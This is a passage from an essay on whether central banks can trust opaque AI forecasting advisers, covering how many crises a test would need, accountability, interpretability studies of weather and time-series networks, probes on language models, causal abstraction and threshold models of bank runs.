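Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest stricter limits, including a higher floor, for AI models that set how much capital a bank must hold. If the standard method requires $10 million of capital, the floor is 70 per cent of that amount and the AI model calculates $4 million, the bank must hold $7 million. The floor limits the damage from a mistake that nobody understands. A central bank could treat its adviser similarly, for instance by letting it move the staff's growth forecast by no more than half a percentage point. But the limit would restrict the adviser most when it had detected something unusual, which might be why the central bank wanted an adviser.

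Regulators seem to be moving towards this sort of compromise. Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for 'responsible use' of AI* (2026) reported that the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued guidelines in October 2026 that let firms vary their approach in proportion to their risks. The compromise works for lenders because they can show within a few years that one model predicts defaults better than another. An authority that wanted to relax the requirement for a crisis adviser would need similar proof.

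### How many crises would a test need?

Suppose one adviser foresees 80 per cent of financial crises and another foresees 60 per cent. A central bank wants to find out which is better. By the usual standards, it accepts a 5 per cent risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one. If it judges each adviser on a separate set of crises, the number it needs for each is

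$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4\big]}{(0.8 - 0.6)^2} \approx 79.$$

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the two standards, the term in square brackets measures how much luck affects the scores, and the denominator is the square of the gap between the advisers.

At one crisis per 43 country-years, 79 crises take about 3,400 country-years. An adviser covering all 38 OECD countries would need 89 years to encounter that many, and the other adviser would need another 79.

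The bank would do better to judge both advisers on the same crises. If the better one foresaw every crisis the other did and some more, about 37 crises would be enough. If their successes were unrelated, the bank would need about 84. Both figures are well below the 158 needed for two separate sets, but even 37 crises would take 42 years to occur.

Crises that happen together aren't independent tests, so clustering pushes the number needed back up. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of crises in a cluster and ρ is how strongly their results are correlated, from 0 to 1. If we guess that clusters contain ten crises and ρ is 0.5, the multiplier is 5.5, and the test needs about 435 crises instead of 79.

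False-alarm rates are much easier to measure, because most years are calm. Telling a rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent takes about 200 calm country-years for each adviser, or a little over five years across the OECD if countries' results are independent. The rate is worth knowing because false alarms can outnumber correct warnings. Over 43 years, an adviser that foresees 80 per cent of crises and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of calm years will give, on average, 0.8 correct warnings and 4.2 false ones, so only about one warning in six will be right.

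Even this count can mislead, because a warning looks like a false alarm if the authority acts on it and prevents the crisis. As Danielsson notes in a set of slides, we don't know about the crises that someone prevented.

The bank could avoid the wait by testing a small statistical model on past crises, provided the model was trained only on earlier data. This wouldn't work as well for a language model, because its training data probably includes how those crises ended. The bank could also generate thousands of crises in a simulated economy, but that would test the adviser on the simulation rather than on the real economy.

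### What an authority owes the public

Even a well-tested adviser leaves a central bank with a political problem, because elected politicians let unelected officials set interest rates partly on the condition that those officials explain themselves. In a speech summarised by the Cleveland Fed (2026), its president, Beth Hammack, said that the Federal Reserve's independence goes hand in hand with its accountability to Congress and the American people.

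In *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?*, Mustacchi (2026) argues that an algorithm can't defend a decision in public or take responsibility for a mistake, and that human oversight means little unless the people involved can understand, question and reject its output. Mustacchi wants a central bank to be able to reconstruct what the AI produced, who reviewed it, which limitations they found, whether anyone overrode it and who took responsibility for using it.

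A bank could keep nearly all of that record for an adviser it couldn't interpret. The record would show who had trusted the forecast, and perhaps that they had trusted it because earlier forecasts were accurate. Doctors give the same kind of reason for prescribing lithium, and a parliamentary committee might reasonably accept it for an estimate of this quarter's growth. But it would be a poor answer to a family that lost its home after the bank let a lender fail, because the adviser would have almost no track record on that kind of decision.

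The public also needs to anticipate the bank's decisions. Central Banking's *Hammack* (2026) reported that Hammack distinguished between explaining the Fed's reaction function, meaning how its decisions respond to the economy, and giving guidance about its future moves. A board that followed an opaque adviser couldn't describe its reaction function from first principles, but it could partly describe it by testing the adviser. The staff could run the adviser on ten thousand invented combinations of inflation and unemployment and publish the interest rates it recommended. Firms and households would then know roughly what to expect, at least in conditions similar to those tested.

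### Where a good record is enough

Tests of this sort don't depend on outcomes, so a bank can run as many as it likes. They can show whether the adviser gives the same answer twice and whether a trivial change in the data reverses its advice. Routine forecasts also build up a track record, as loans do. One bad quarterly estimate does little harm, so an adviser's operators can probably manage without an explanation if it has forecast growth well for ten years in varied conditions and they drop it when its errors start to grow.

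Good forecasts are less useful when the board wants to know what to do. According to Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, models can fit the same outcomes equally well and still support different interventions. A hundred recorded cases of a disease could mean 1,000 infections of which doctors detect a tenth, or 200 of which they detect half. Similarly, bank lending might be falling because firms don't want to borrow or because banks are too weak to lend. Two advisers could forecast the fall equally well even if one's model supported cutting interest rates and the other's supported repairing the banks. More data of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation was right. Mukundan and colleagues would look for a different kind of evidence and, if they couldn't find any, ask whether the proposed action is justified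 under every explanation that remains possible.

An accurate forecast can be dangerous to act on. In a well-known example from medicine, researchers trained a network to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, and it rated patients with asthma as low risk. Those patients died less often in the data because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the forecast to decide who could go home would have sent away some of the patients who most needed treatment. Similarly, an economic adviser might learn that large banks in trouble seldom collapse, when they survive because governments rescue them. Its forecasts would be accurate until a government relied on them and withheld a rescue.

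Supporters of testing can fairly reply that the system should be tested on the exact decision it will inform. A hospital can do this in a careful trial, but a central bank can't experiment with rescues. It would have to find the problem by examining what the adviser had learned, or rely on someone on its staff thinking to ask about rescues.

An opaque warning of a crisis can still be useful if the board treats it like a positive screening test, which doctors follow with a biopsy before deciding on surgery. A warning that is right one time in six is a good reason to send supervisors to examine the banks' funding, but the board would need to know what they found before closing a bank.

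## Do networks that predict complex systems hold concepts people recognise?

Most of the evidence that networks contain recognisable concepts comes from models trained on text and pictures. People used those concepts to write the text, so we would expect the network to learn at least some of them. That reason doesn't apply to a forecasting network trained only on measurements. The best-studied networks of this kind forecast the weather, a complex system whose important patterns already have names.

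### Storms inside a weather model

GraphCast, a network from Google DeepMind, forecasts global weather. It takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, predicts the state six hours ahead, and repeats the step to forecast further ahead. It has 36.7 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model, and its training data contained no labels for hurricanes or any other kind of weather. The network represents the globe as a mesh of 40,962 points, and each layer computes an activation of 512 numbers at every point.

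In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, MacMillan and Ouellette (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder on one of the weather model's middle layers. The autoencoder had 4,096 features and used 32 of them to describe each activation. They then tested how well each feature detected tropical cyclones that people had marked on maps.

They graded the detectors with the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the points a detector flags that really are in a cyclone, and recall is the share of the cyclone's points that it flags:

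$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

Suppose a cyclone covers 100 points, and a feature flags 120 points, 55 of them inside the cyclone. The precision is 46 per cent, the recall is 55 per cent and the F1 score is 0.50. Ordinary accuracy would be useless here because points outside cyclones outnumber points inside them by about 10,000 to one. A detector that never flagged anything would be right 99.99 per cent of the time, but its F1 score would be zero.

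The best feature scored 0.48, while the best of the 512 individual numbers scored 0.01, about as well as a random guess. So GraphCast encoded something like a cyclone in a combination of numbers rather than in any single one. The feature was active in every major ocean basin where cyclones occur, and it followed individual storms such as Hurricane Ida in 2021. But it was a rough detector. With equal precision and recall, a score of 0.48 means the feature misses about half of the cyclone's area, and about half of the points it flags are outside the cyclone.

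Two other features rose and fell with the extent of Arctic and Antarctic sea ice, although GraphCast receives no data on ice. MacMillan and Ouellette suggest that the network infers the ice from its effects on the atmosphere, but stress that they found only a correlation. Sea ice follows the seasons, so a feature that tracked only the time of year would also match the ice fairly well. A better test would be to check whether the features follow the ice in years when it is unusually low.

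Some features were active along the lines of GraphCast's own mesh, so they reflected how engineers had built the network rather than the weather. MacMillan and Ouellette also trained a dictionary on a copy of GraphCast with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Its features also had daily and seasonal rhythms, because the weather data have them. But they mostly marked particular regions of the globe, while the trained network's features corresponded much better to weather patterns. This comparison helps distinguish what GraphCast learned from patterns that were already in its input.

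### Strengthening a hurricane

A feature that is active over hurricanes might only be detecting something simpler, such as strong rotation at certain latitudes. To test how much GraphCast's forecasts depended on the cyclone feature, MacMillan and Ouellette started a forecast of Hurricane Ida as the storm was intensifying and multiplied the feature by a fixed factor between 0.5 and 1.5 at each of 40 six-hour steps. Higher factors produced stronger storms. At 1.5 the storm grew in a way no real storm could, but in the other runs it kept roughly its usual path and faded after reaching land.

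They also checked whether the altered storms obeyed physics. Around the centre of a cyclone, the inward pull of low pressure has to balance the outward forces on the circling air:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r} = \frac{v^2}{r} + f v.$$

The left side is the pull, which depends on how steeply the pressure changes with distance from the centre. On the right, *v* is the wind speed, *r* is the distance from the centre and *f* reflects the Earth's rotation. At 50 kilometres from the centre, with *f* at 0.00006 per second, winds of 50 metres per second require a pull of 0.053 metres per second squared, and winds of 60 metres per second require 0.076. So for winds a fifth faster, the pressure gradient has to be more than 40 per cent steeper. A network that had only learned to draw faster winds over hurricanes would get the pressure gradient wrong.

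GraphCast's storms kept the balance under moderate changes to the feature. This is better evidence than the F1 score that the network encodes something close to what meteorologists mean by a cyclone. However, MacMillan and Ouellette leave open whether the feature itself captures the physics or later layers repaired the forecast after the change disturbed it.

### Different dictionaries, different features

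A sparse autoencoder starts training from random numbers, so two of them can learn different dictionaries from the same activations. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained five dictionaries on the same layer of GraphCast and compared them on 205 cyclones from 2018 and 2019. Each dictionary had a feature that matched the cyclones' positions, but the feature differed between dictionaries. The best feature's typical F1 score ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. It scored far higher than the second-best feature in one dictionary, but only 0.027 higher in another.

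Liu and colleagues also looked for features that matched a storm's strength and the pattern of pressure around it. To measure how widely a property was spread, they calculated an effective number of features,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2},$$

where *p* is each feature's share of the total match. If one feature has the whole match, the number is 1. If four features share it equally, the number is 1/(4 × 0.25²) = 4. In the dictionary they studied most closely, position was spread over about 18 features, the pressure pattern over about 60 and strength over about 700. The last figure may partly reflect a lenient measure, because a feature could earn some credit just by being moderately active in most storms.

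In all five dictionaries, several features matched each property, and a smaller group matched both position and pressure. The information about cyclones therefore seems to be a stable part of GraphCast, while the individual features depend partly on how each dictionary happened to train. A central bank might display a feature labelled "banks short of funding" next to its adviser's forecast, but another dictionary trained on the same adviser might divide that concept differently. The staff could train several dictionaries and rely only on what those dictionaries had in common.

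For Hurricane Dorian in 2019, the leading feature reached an F1 score of 0.846 once the storm had intensified, but it was weak and covered only part of the storm while Dorian was still developing. A supervisor would most want to see a crisis at that early stage. In GraphCast's deeper layers, the leading features matched a storm's position six hours later better than its current position, so an operator would need to know whether a reading described the present or the forecast.

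A dictionary can also miss a concept that the network has. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) compared two dictionaries for another weather model, SONNY. One was standard, and the other let each feature learn its own response curve. Both had a feature within 3 degrees of the centre of Typhoon Mangkhut in 2018. For the European heatwave of June 2019, the new dictionary had a feature over western Europe, but the standard one's closest match was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East. Changing individual features of the new dictionary shifted SONNY's temperature forecasts by up to 3 °C.

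Two case studies can't show which kind of dictionary is better in general, and the standard one reproduced SONNY's activations slightly more accurately. But they do show why failing to find a concept is weak evidence that a network lacks it. If a bank's staff found no feature for a funding squeeze, the adviser might not have encoded the concept, or the dictionary might have missed it. This makes it harder to justify discounting the adviser's advice for lacking that concept.

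### Networks that forecast any series of numbers

A general forecasting network is trained on many unrelated series, such as electricity use, sales and temperatures, and can then forecast a series that was not in its training data. Such networks are closer than GraphCast to what a central bank might use, but researchers have only recently begun to look inside them. *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models* (2025) tests these networks for seven concepts, including trends, level shifts and random walks, and reports that less is known about what they encode than about what language and vision networks encode.

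Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained dictionaries of features at six points inside Chronos-T5, a forecasting network with 710 million parameters. Mishra then ran the network on artificial series with known properties and labelled each feature with the property it correlated with most, if the correlation was strong enough. Only 17 per cent of the 49,152 features got a label, such as upward jumps in level, seasonal patterns or high volatility.

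Labelled features weren't necessarily the ones the forecasts depended on. In the final layer of the part that reads the series, 60 per cent of features had labels, yet removing 64 features at once slightly improved the forecasts. In a middle layer, where only 26 per cent had labels, removing 64 raised the forecast error about tenfold. An operator who read only the labelled features would miss much of what drove the forecast.

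Mishra also removed features one at a time. The forecasts got worse in all 392 experiments, which Mishra takes as confirmation that every feature matters. But the results suggest that some of the harm came from replacing the real activation with the dictionary's imperfect copy, whichever feature was missing. In the larger of two experiments on the final layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount, about 2.4, and removing more, up to all 200, left it at that level. MacMillan and Ouellette avoided this problem by adding the copy's error back before continuing the forecast.

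We can't tell what a dictionary's features mean from how accurately it copies a network, either. Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, designed a dictionary for forecasting networks, with some features shared by all the variables and others each specific to one variable. It preserved the network's forecasts better than four other kinds of dictionary, but it wasn't consistently better at matching features to measurable properties of the data, such as slope or volatility. Liu and Xie therefore recommend testing the features' meaning separately.

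Even a correct label may not help a board much. An upward jump in level could come from a rise in the oil price, a wave of withdrawals from a bank or a change in how statisticians count the unemployed. A network that receives only a column of numbers cannot distinguish these causes, so an economist who learns that the forecast responded to a jump still has to work out why the jump happened.

### What a language model encodes about places and firms

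Language models do receive the names of things, and their training text includes a great deal about economies. In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) tested whether the models' activations contain more economic information than their answers. All three work at the Bank of England, but the views in the paper are their own.

The researchers gave a language model the start of a sentence, such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was". They recorded the number the model gave to complete it and the activation at the last word, which was a list of 4,096 numbers in their main model. They then fitted a linear probe to predict the true statistic from the activation. They tested the probe only on counties in states it had not trained on, so it could not succeed by memorising that counties in Mississippi tend to be poor.

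The model's written answers were at least as accurate as the probe's estimates for common statistics like population and unemployment, but the probe did much better on obscure ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue. The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 if the estimates put all the counties in the right order and 0 if their order is unrelated to the true one. Across the county and company statistics, the probe scored 0.16 higher on average for models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. With only 50 labelled examples, it beat the written answers on nearly every statistic.

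Reasoning at length didn't close the gap, even though a reasoning model typically wrote about 1,800 tokens per question and the ordinary version wrote eight. The reasoning helped with a few of the hardest statistics, but the probe still did better on most of them. Asking an AI adviser may therefore not be the best way for a central bank to find out what the adviser has encoded about a region's mortgages.

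It is less clear that the model contains a concept of mortgage arrears. A county's activation might reflect its income, house prices and location, and the probe might learn from its 50 examples how arrears tend to vary with them. Part of the knowledge would then be in the probe. The team's other results are consistent with this. A network trained on the activations for other statistics usually predicted a new one less accurately than the written answers did. Predictions of American unemployment after training on unemployment in Britain and Europe were also less accurate on average.

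They did get around the lack of labels by adding the language model's own written answers to the training data as rough labels for the new statistic. The resulting estimates beat those answers by 7.2 percentage points on average. This would be useful to a statistics office with gaps in its data. But all these statistics describe how places or firms differed in a single year. Knowing which counties had the most overdue mortgages in 2019 is not enough to predict what would happen to those mortgages if interest rates rose.

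### Inflation in prices and inflation in birds

Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) at Delft University of Technology had already shown, in *Position*, how easily a probe can mislead. They took a language model that other researchers had trained to classify sentences from the US Federal Reserve by whether they favoured higher or lower interest rates, and fitted probes to predict inflation from its activations. The probes worked better on later layers than on earlier ones, as researchers have also found in other networks. Someone might have concluded from these results that the model had learned about inflation by reading central bankers' speeches.

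The team then wrote new sentences about rising and falling prices, and matching sentences about rising and falling numbers of birds, including one that warned of drifting into "dovelation territory". The probe predicted higher inflation for sentences about rising prices than for random noise, and lower inflation for sentences about falling prices. It did the same for the birds, though somewhat less strongly, so the wording was apparently enough to change its prediction, whatever the sentence was about.

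Overall, the probe predicted inflation neither significantly better nor significantly worse than a simple model that uses only inflation's own past. In another experiment, Altmeyer and colleagues gave an untrained network data that included noisy coordinates of places. A probe recovered a rough map of the world from the network's activations, because they retained enough of the information in the input.

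The probe was trained only on Federal Reserve sentences, which are never about birds, so it had no reason to ignore parts of the activation that birds and prices share. A probe trained on both subjects might have separated them, so the result doesn't prove that the language model confuses the two. The experiment does show that success on ordinary data isn't enough to establish what a probe has found. A central bank's staff would also need to test the probe on inputs that resemble the concept but shouldn't count, and on an untrained copy of the network.

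The untrained-network explanation fits the results of Buckmann and colleagues less well. Someone who hasn't read about a county can infer little about its mortgages from its name, and their probes worked in states the probes weren't trained on. This suggests that the language models had learned something about the places.

### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A board needs more than a list of the concepts in its adviser. It wants to know how the adviser relates them, for example what it has encoded about the effect of a rate cut on lending. Planetary motion is a good place to test whether a network has learned such a relationship, because the right answer is known. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

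$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2},$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. The same law covers many things besides orbits, including the fall of an apple.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network of the kind used in language models on ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the planets' positions. They then trained it further on a few examples to predict the force on each planet. If what the network had learned was organised around Newton's law, those examples should have been enough.

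The model's force predictions were poor. A search for the formula that best described them gave a different result for each of five samples of solar systems, and none made physical sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and didn't depend on distance at all. For a comparison model given the true masses, velocities and positions, the search found Newton's law every time.

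Experiments with the board game Othello suggest that networks may instead learn enough about the board to continue the game, without learning the exact position. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on the moves of 20 million games, and the networks usually predicted legal moves. When the team trained one to reconstruct the board, it made mistakes, but its incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same next moves as the real ones.

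In a further test, the researchers gave each board a random label, trained a network on some examples and checked whether it treated sequences of moves alike when they led to the same board. A network that had already trained on the 20 million games scored 0.70 out of 1, while the same kind of network without that training scored 0.71.

A network that forecasts the economy could take a similar shortcut. Two economies might have the same outlook for next quarter although one has much weaker banks. Treating them alike would add little to the network's training error, because the weakness seldom affects the next quarter's figures. But the difference would be crucial to a board deciding whether to rescue a lender.

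### Kepler or Newton?

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) found that the design of the experiment was partly to blame. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started the network with unrelated numbers for each bin. The network had to learn that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, and it did so imperfectly. Without a good map of space, it could hardly compute the distance between a planet and the sun, which the law of gravity requires.

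When they used ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training, what the network encoded depended on how many past positions it could use. With 100, it encoded the dimensions of the planet's ellipse, and a probe accounted for 99.8 per cent of their variation. With only two, it encoded the force, and a probe accounted for 99.9 per cent of its variation. Newton's law can determine the next position from the previous two, so the shorter memory pushed the network towards that law. Both versions encoded concepts that a physicist would recognise.

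The network that fitted ellipses made better forecasts because a long history made it less sensitive to noise, so anyone choosing between the two on their forecasting record would have chosen Kepler's approach. That choice would matter only if the orbits changed. If a passing object knocked a planet onto a new orbit, a network that fitted an ellipse to 100 positions would keep using positions from the old orbit, while one that needed only the latest two could adjust almost at once. A change in economic policy is more like that disturbance than like another lap of the same orbit. The researchers similarly speculate that a network needs the underlying law to cope with truly unfamiliar cases, though they didn't test this.

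The result also exposes a weakness of probes. Even in the network that fitted ellipses, a probe for the force accounted for about 90 per cent of the force's variation. The researchers could tell that this was the wrong description only because the ellipse scored 99.8 per cent. Economic data are so noisy that 90 per cent would look excellent, and there might be no higher score to compare it with. As Vafa and colleagues observe, when probes can read several descriptions from the same activations, they can't show which one the network uses.

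### Has anyone decoded an economic adviser?

No published study appears to have decoded how a network represents economic cause and effect. Researchers have found economic facts and concepts in language models, and in forecasting networks they have found general shapes such as jumps and trends. Montes-Galdón attributed movements in trend inflation to groups of indicators, which shows how much each input mattered but not how the networks inside Deep-π* represent the economy.

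The closest economic study is *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025). It starts from a dictionary of 131,072 language-model features, on subjects from finance to cooking, and selects and labels those with an economic meaning. It then estimates how much each concept contributes to the model's macroeconomic forecasts, and changes individual features to see how the output responds, much like turning up a cyclone feature in a weather model.

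But strengthening a feature may not reveal cause and effect in the economy. Central banks tend to raise interest rates when they expect inflation, so high rates often come just before high inflation in past data. A network trained on those data could have clear features for both, and strengthening the interest-rate feature might raise its inflation forecast. That result would accurately describe the network, but a central bank's board that used it to guide policy would wrongly cut rates to fight inflation.

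Researchers could catch a mistake like this in GraphCast because the altered storm had to satisfy known equations. Economists also have some equations that always hold, such as the rule that every loan is an asset for the lender and a debt for the borrower. They could use these to check that an altered forecast still added up. But the accounts would balance whether households responded to a rate rise by saving more or less, so this check would miss the most important error, which is getting that response wrong.

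The weather researchers also had far more data than economists would have. GraphCast's dictionary drew on about 58,000 snapshots of the entire atmosphere, one every six hours for 40 years. Quarterly statistics for one country over the same period would give 160 snapshots. The two years that Liu and colleagues studied had 205 cyclones, each with recorded positions and wind speeds. At the average rate, the OECD countries would have had about two national financial crises in that time, and economists would disagree about when they began.

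The physics of the atmosphere is also the same in 2026 as in 1979, so a feature that researchers label as a cyclone using one decade's storms should still represent cyclones in the next. But a label for an economic feature can go out of date. Before 2008, a feature for bank funding stress might have depended on how freely banks lent to one another overnight. If new rules later led banks to rely less on such loans, the feature could stay inactive during a real funding shortage and mislead operators, even though its label was originally correct.

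Simulated economies could provide some of what is missing. *Learning the Macroeconomic Language* (2025) describes a forecasting network trained on both real data and data from a structural model. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) offers a set of artificial economies, built from structural models, for testing whether networks can predict the effects of changed conditions. Researchers would know the equations of a simulated economy, as Vafa's team knew the law of gravity, and could check whether a network had learned them. They could also change the policy partway through a simulation and see whether a feature kept its meaning. Success would show that decoding can work for an economy whose people behave as the equations require.

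## Does a whole economy have a short explanation?

Suppose a central bank could read everything its AI adviser had encoded about the economy, and all of it was correct. If the adviser had encoded the habits of ten million households, the board could look up any of them and still not know what a rate cut would do. Better tools for reading networks wouldn't help, because the obstacle would lie in the economy itself.

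Researchers who treat economies as complex systems give some reason to think that an economy has no short explanation. SFI Press, the Santa Fe Institute's publisher, introduces *The Economy as an Evolving Complex System IV* (2026) by describing an economy as a web in which a shock to one strand spreads in ways that are hard to predict. But a system that is hard to predict can still have a short explanation if most of its details don't affect the answer.

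### When a few totals can replace the details

If every household spends 60 per cent of any extra income, giving any household an extra 100 raises total spending by 60. A board can therefore work out total spending from total income, without looking at individual households.

Now suppose one household spends 90 per cent of any extra income and another spends 30 per cent. Moving 100 of income from the second to the first raises their combined spending by 60, because the first spends 90 more and the second spends 30 less. Total income stays the same, so no formula that uses only total income can correctly predict total spending.

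A slightly longer summary can still work. If every household in the country is like one of these two, the board needs two totals, one for each group. The length of the explanation depends on the number of groups that behave differently, which may be far smaller than the number of households.

A bad summary can look good for years. If extra income has always been split equally between the two groups, spending will have risen by 60 for every extra 100, and a model trained on that record will forecast well. When the government first sends cheques only to the households that spend 90 per cent, the model's forecast will be a third too low. The pattern breaks even though nobody's behaviour has changed, unlike in the Lucas critique, where a pattern breaks because people respond to a new policy.

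### A test for summaries

A causal abstraction is a summary that stays correct when someone intervenes. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, define it by comparing two procedures. You can intervene on the parts of the detailed system and then summarise the result, or you can summarise first and make the corresponding change to the summary. The summary is sound if both procedures always give the same answer:

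$$\tau\big(M_L(u, i)\big) = M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\, \omega(i)\big).$$

*M_L* is the detailed model and *M_H* is the summary. The circumstances are *u* and the intervention is *i*. τ summarises the outcome, τ_U summarises the circumstances, and ω translates the intervention into the summary's terms.

A summary can fail when 100 is given to the household that spends 90 per cent of its income. Spending rises by 90 in the detailed model but by only 60 in the summary, which treats the gift as "raise total income by 100".

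Beckers and Halpern also work through a case in which a summary stays sound even though the parts it covers behave differently. In household terms, suppose three households shop at two stores, A and B, and each spends 60 per cent of any extra income. The first spends all of that at store A, the second splits it equally between the stores, and the third spends most of it at store B. For every 1 that average income rises, average takings per store rise by 0.6 × 3/2 = 0.9, whichever household gets the money. This holds wherever the households shop, provided they all spend the same share of extra income at the two stores.

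Whether a summary is sound also depends on which interventions people intend to make. In another of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a campaign can run two advertisements to influence 99 voters in three groups of 33. Three group totals can replace the 99 voters because everyone in a group responds to the advertisements the same way. But it isn't clear what change to a group total would correspond to persuading voter 3 alone. A change in interest rates reaches everybody, like an advertisement, while rescuing one bank is more like persuading voter 3. An economy might therefore have a short explanation that is good enough for setting interest rates but not for resolving a banking crisis.

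Exact summaries are probably rare. Dyer, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Interventionally Consistent Surrogates for Agent-based Simulators*, consider it unrealistic to expect one for a simulation of many interacting agents, because people often build such simulations where simple models have failed. They measure a summary's average error over the policies someone might try. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses the largest error instead. If a summary is off by 0.1 for 99 policies and by 10 for the hundredth, its average error is about 0.2, but a board that needed the hundredth policy would get a result that is off by 10.

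Dyer and colleagues tested their approach on a simulated epidemic, in which people on a grid catch a disease from their neighbours, recover and later become susceptible again. The summaries tracked only how many people were in each of the three states. One summary used textbook epidemic equations, another added a neural network to the equations, and the last used a network alone. The researchers trained each with and without examples of lockdowns, then measured its error on runs that included them:

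| Summary | Error if trained with lockdowns | Error if trained without lockdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook equations | 8.2 | 22.4 |
| Equations and network | 3.4 | 18.5 |
| Network alone | 3.5 | 49.4 |

In one example, the combined model trained without lockdowns predicted that a lockdown would temporarily increase infections. Yet its error on ordinary runs was 2.5, compared with 3.6 for the version trained with lockdowns. Anyone who chose between the two by their accuracy on ordinary runs would therefore have picked the one that was wrong about the lockdown.

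The table also shows that a short explanation can be less accurate. The textbook equations fit on a few lines, but even when their training included lockdowns, they had more than twice the error of the combined model. They also relied on a small network to convert the grid's infection rates into quantities the equations could use.

The same test can check an explanation of a neural network. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) and *Causal Abstraction* (2023), Geiger and colleagues treat the network as the detailed system and the proposed explanation as the summary. Their main tool is the interchange intervention, which copies part of an activation from one run of the network into another. Suppose someone claims that an adviser forecasts growth by adding the contributions of consumer spending and investment. With spring data, the contributions are 0.4 and −0.1, so the forecast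 is 0.3 per cent. With autumn data, spending contributes 0.9. If researchers copy the activation that supposedly represents spending from the autumn run into the spring run, the forecast should become 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 per cent.

An explanation that passes the interchange tests describes the adviser accurately, but it may not describe the economy accurately. If the adviser had wrongly learned that households spend 60 per cent of extra income, an explanation that reported this would pass every test and still mislead the government about how much of its cheques households would spend.

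### How one depositor can decide the outcome

The households' spending can be added up because each household decides without waiting to see what the others do. In a bank run, each depositor's decision depends on what other depositors do, so we may learn almost nothing about the outcome from the average depositor.

Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, gives each person a threshold, the number or share of others who must act before that person does. The main example is a riot, but *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* lists bank runs among the uses of such models. If *F*(*x*) is the share of depositors whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r* is the share who have withdrawn their money so far, then

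$$r_{t+1} = F(r_t).$$

The two banks described earlier are nearly identical, with 100 depositors each. In the bank that fails, the thresholds run from 0 to 99, so *F*(1%) is 2 per cent and the first withdrawal sets off the next. In the bank that survives, one depositor's threshold is 2 instead of 1, so *F*(1%) is 1 per cent and the run stops after the first withdrawal. The average threshold is 49.5 in the first bank and 49.51 in the second.

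The average threshold is a very poor summary by the standard of causal abstraction, but the mechanism can be explained in one sentence: each person withdraws once enough others have, and the run stops when nobody left is willing to go next.

The even spread of thresholds makes this an extreme case. Granovetter also studied thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied the standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread. About four of the 100 depositors withdraw at a standard deviation of 12, and nearly all of them do at 13, with the jump at about 12.2. Below 12.2, the run stalls early because everyone willing to withdraw at that stage already has. A wider spread means more depositors with very low thresholds, and above 12.2 there are enough of them to keep the run going.

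A bank's board could still use this mathematical explanation, although Granovetter saw no obvious sociological one to go with it. If the staff estimated the standard deviation at 12.5, give or take 1, they couldn't forecast whether there would be a run. But the board would know that the bank was close to the tipping point, and that anything that made depositors slower to react would help.

Some outcomes have no deeper explanation than luck. Suppose thresholds in a city are evenly spread from 0 to 99 per cent, and each bank's 100 depositors are a random sample of the population. By Granovetter's calculation, there is a 37 per cent chance that a bank has no depositor with a threshold of 0, so no run begins. There is another 14 per cent chance that one depositor withdraws and nobody has the threshold of 1 needed to follow. About half of the banks would see at most one withdrawal, while others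 suffered serious runs. An adviser that compared a failed bank's loans with its neighbour's might find a plausible reason for the failure, even though the cause was the chance mix of depositors.

Real behaviour may be less sensitive to small differences. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in what individuals do can make the collective outcome more predictable. Suppose each depositor has a 1 per cent chance each day of withdrawing for private reasons. In the bank where the run stopped after one withdrawal, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of the other 99 depositors does so on the first day, and a 95 per cent chance within three days. One such withdrawal would restart the run. Both banks would almost certainly fail, and the operators would no longer need to know about the one depositor who differed.

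### Hard to predict or hard to explain?

People can understand an adviser even when they can't predict the economy, just as anyone can explain how a lottery machine picks its numbers though nobody can predict them. The operators of the bank with a standard deviation close to 12.2 couldn't predict a run. But if an adviser gave even odds of a run whenever it estimated the standard deviation at about 12.2, they could predict its answer. They could also spot a mistake if the adviser gave such a bank a 1 per cent chance of failing.

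In *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) argues more radically that some systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that the only general way to find out what they will do is to simulate every step or watch them. The main examples are cellular automata, in which each cell in a row changes according to a fixed rule about its neighbours. If every cell switches between black and white at each step, anyone can work out that each cell will have its original colour after a million steps. For other rules that are just as short, no such shortcut is apparent.

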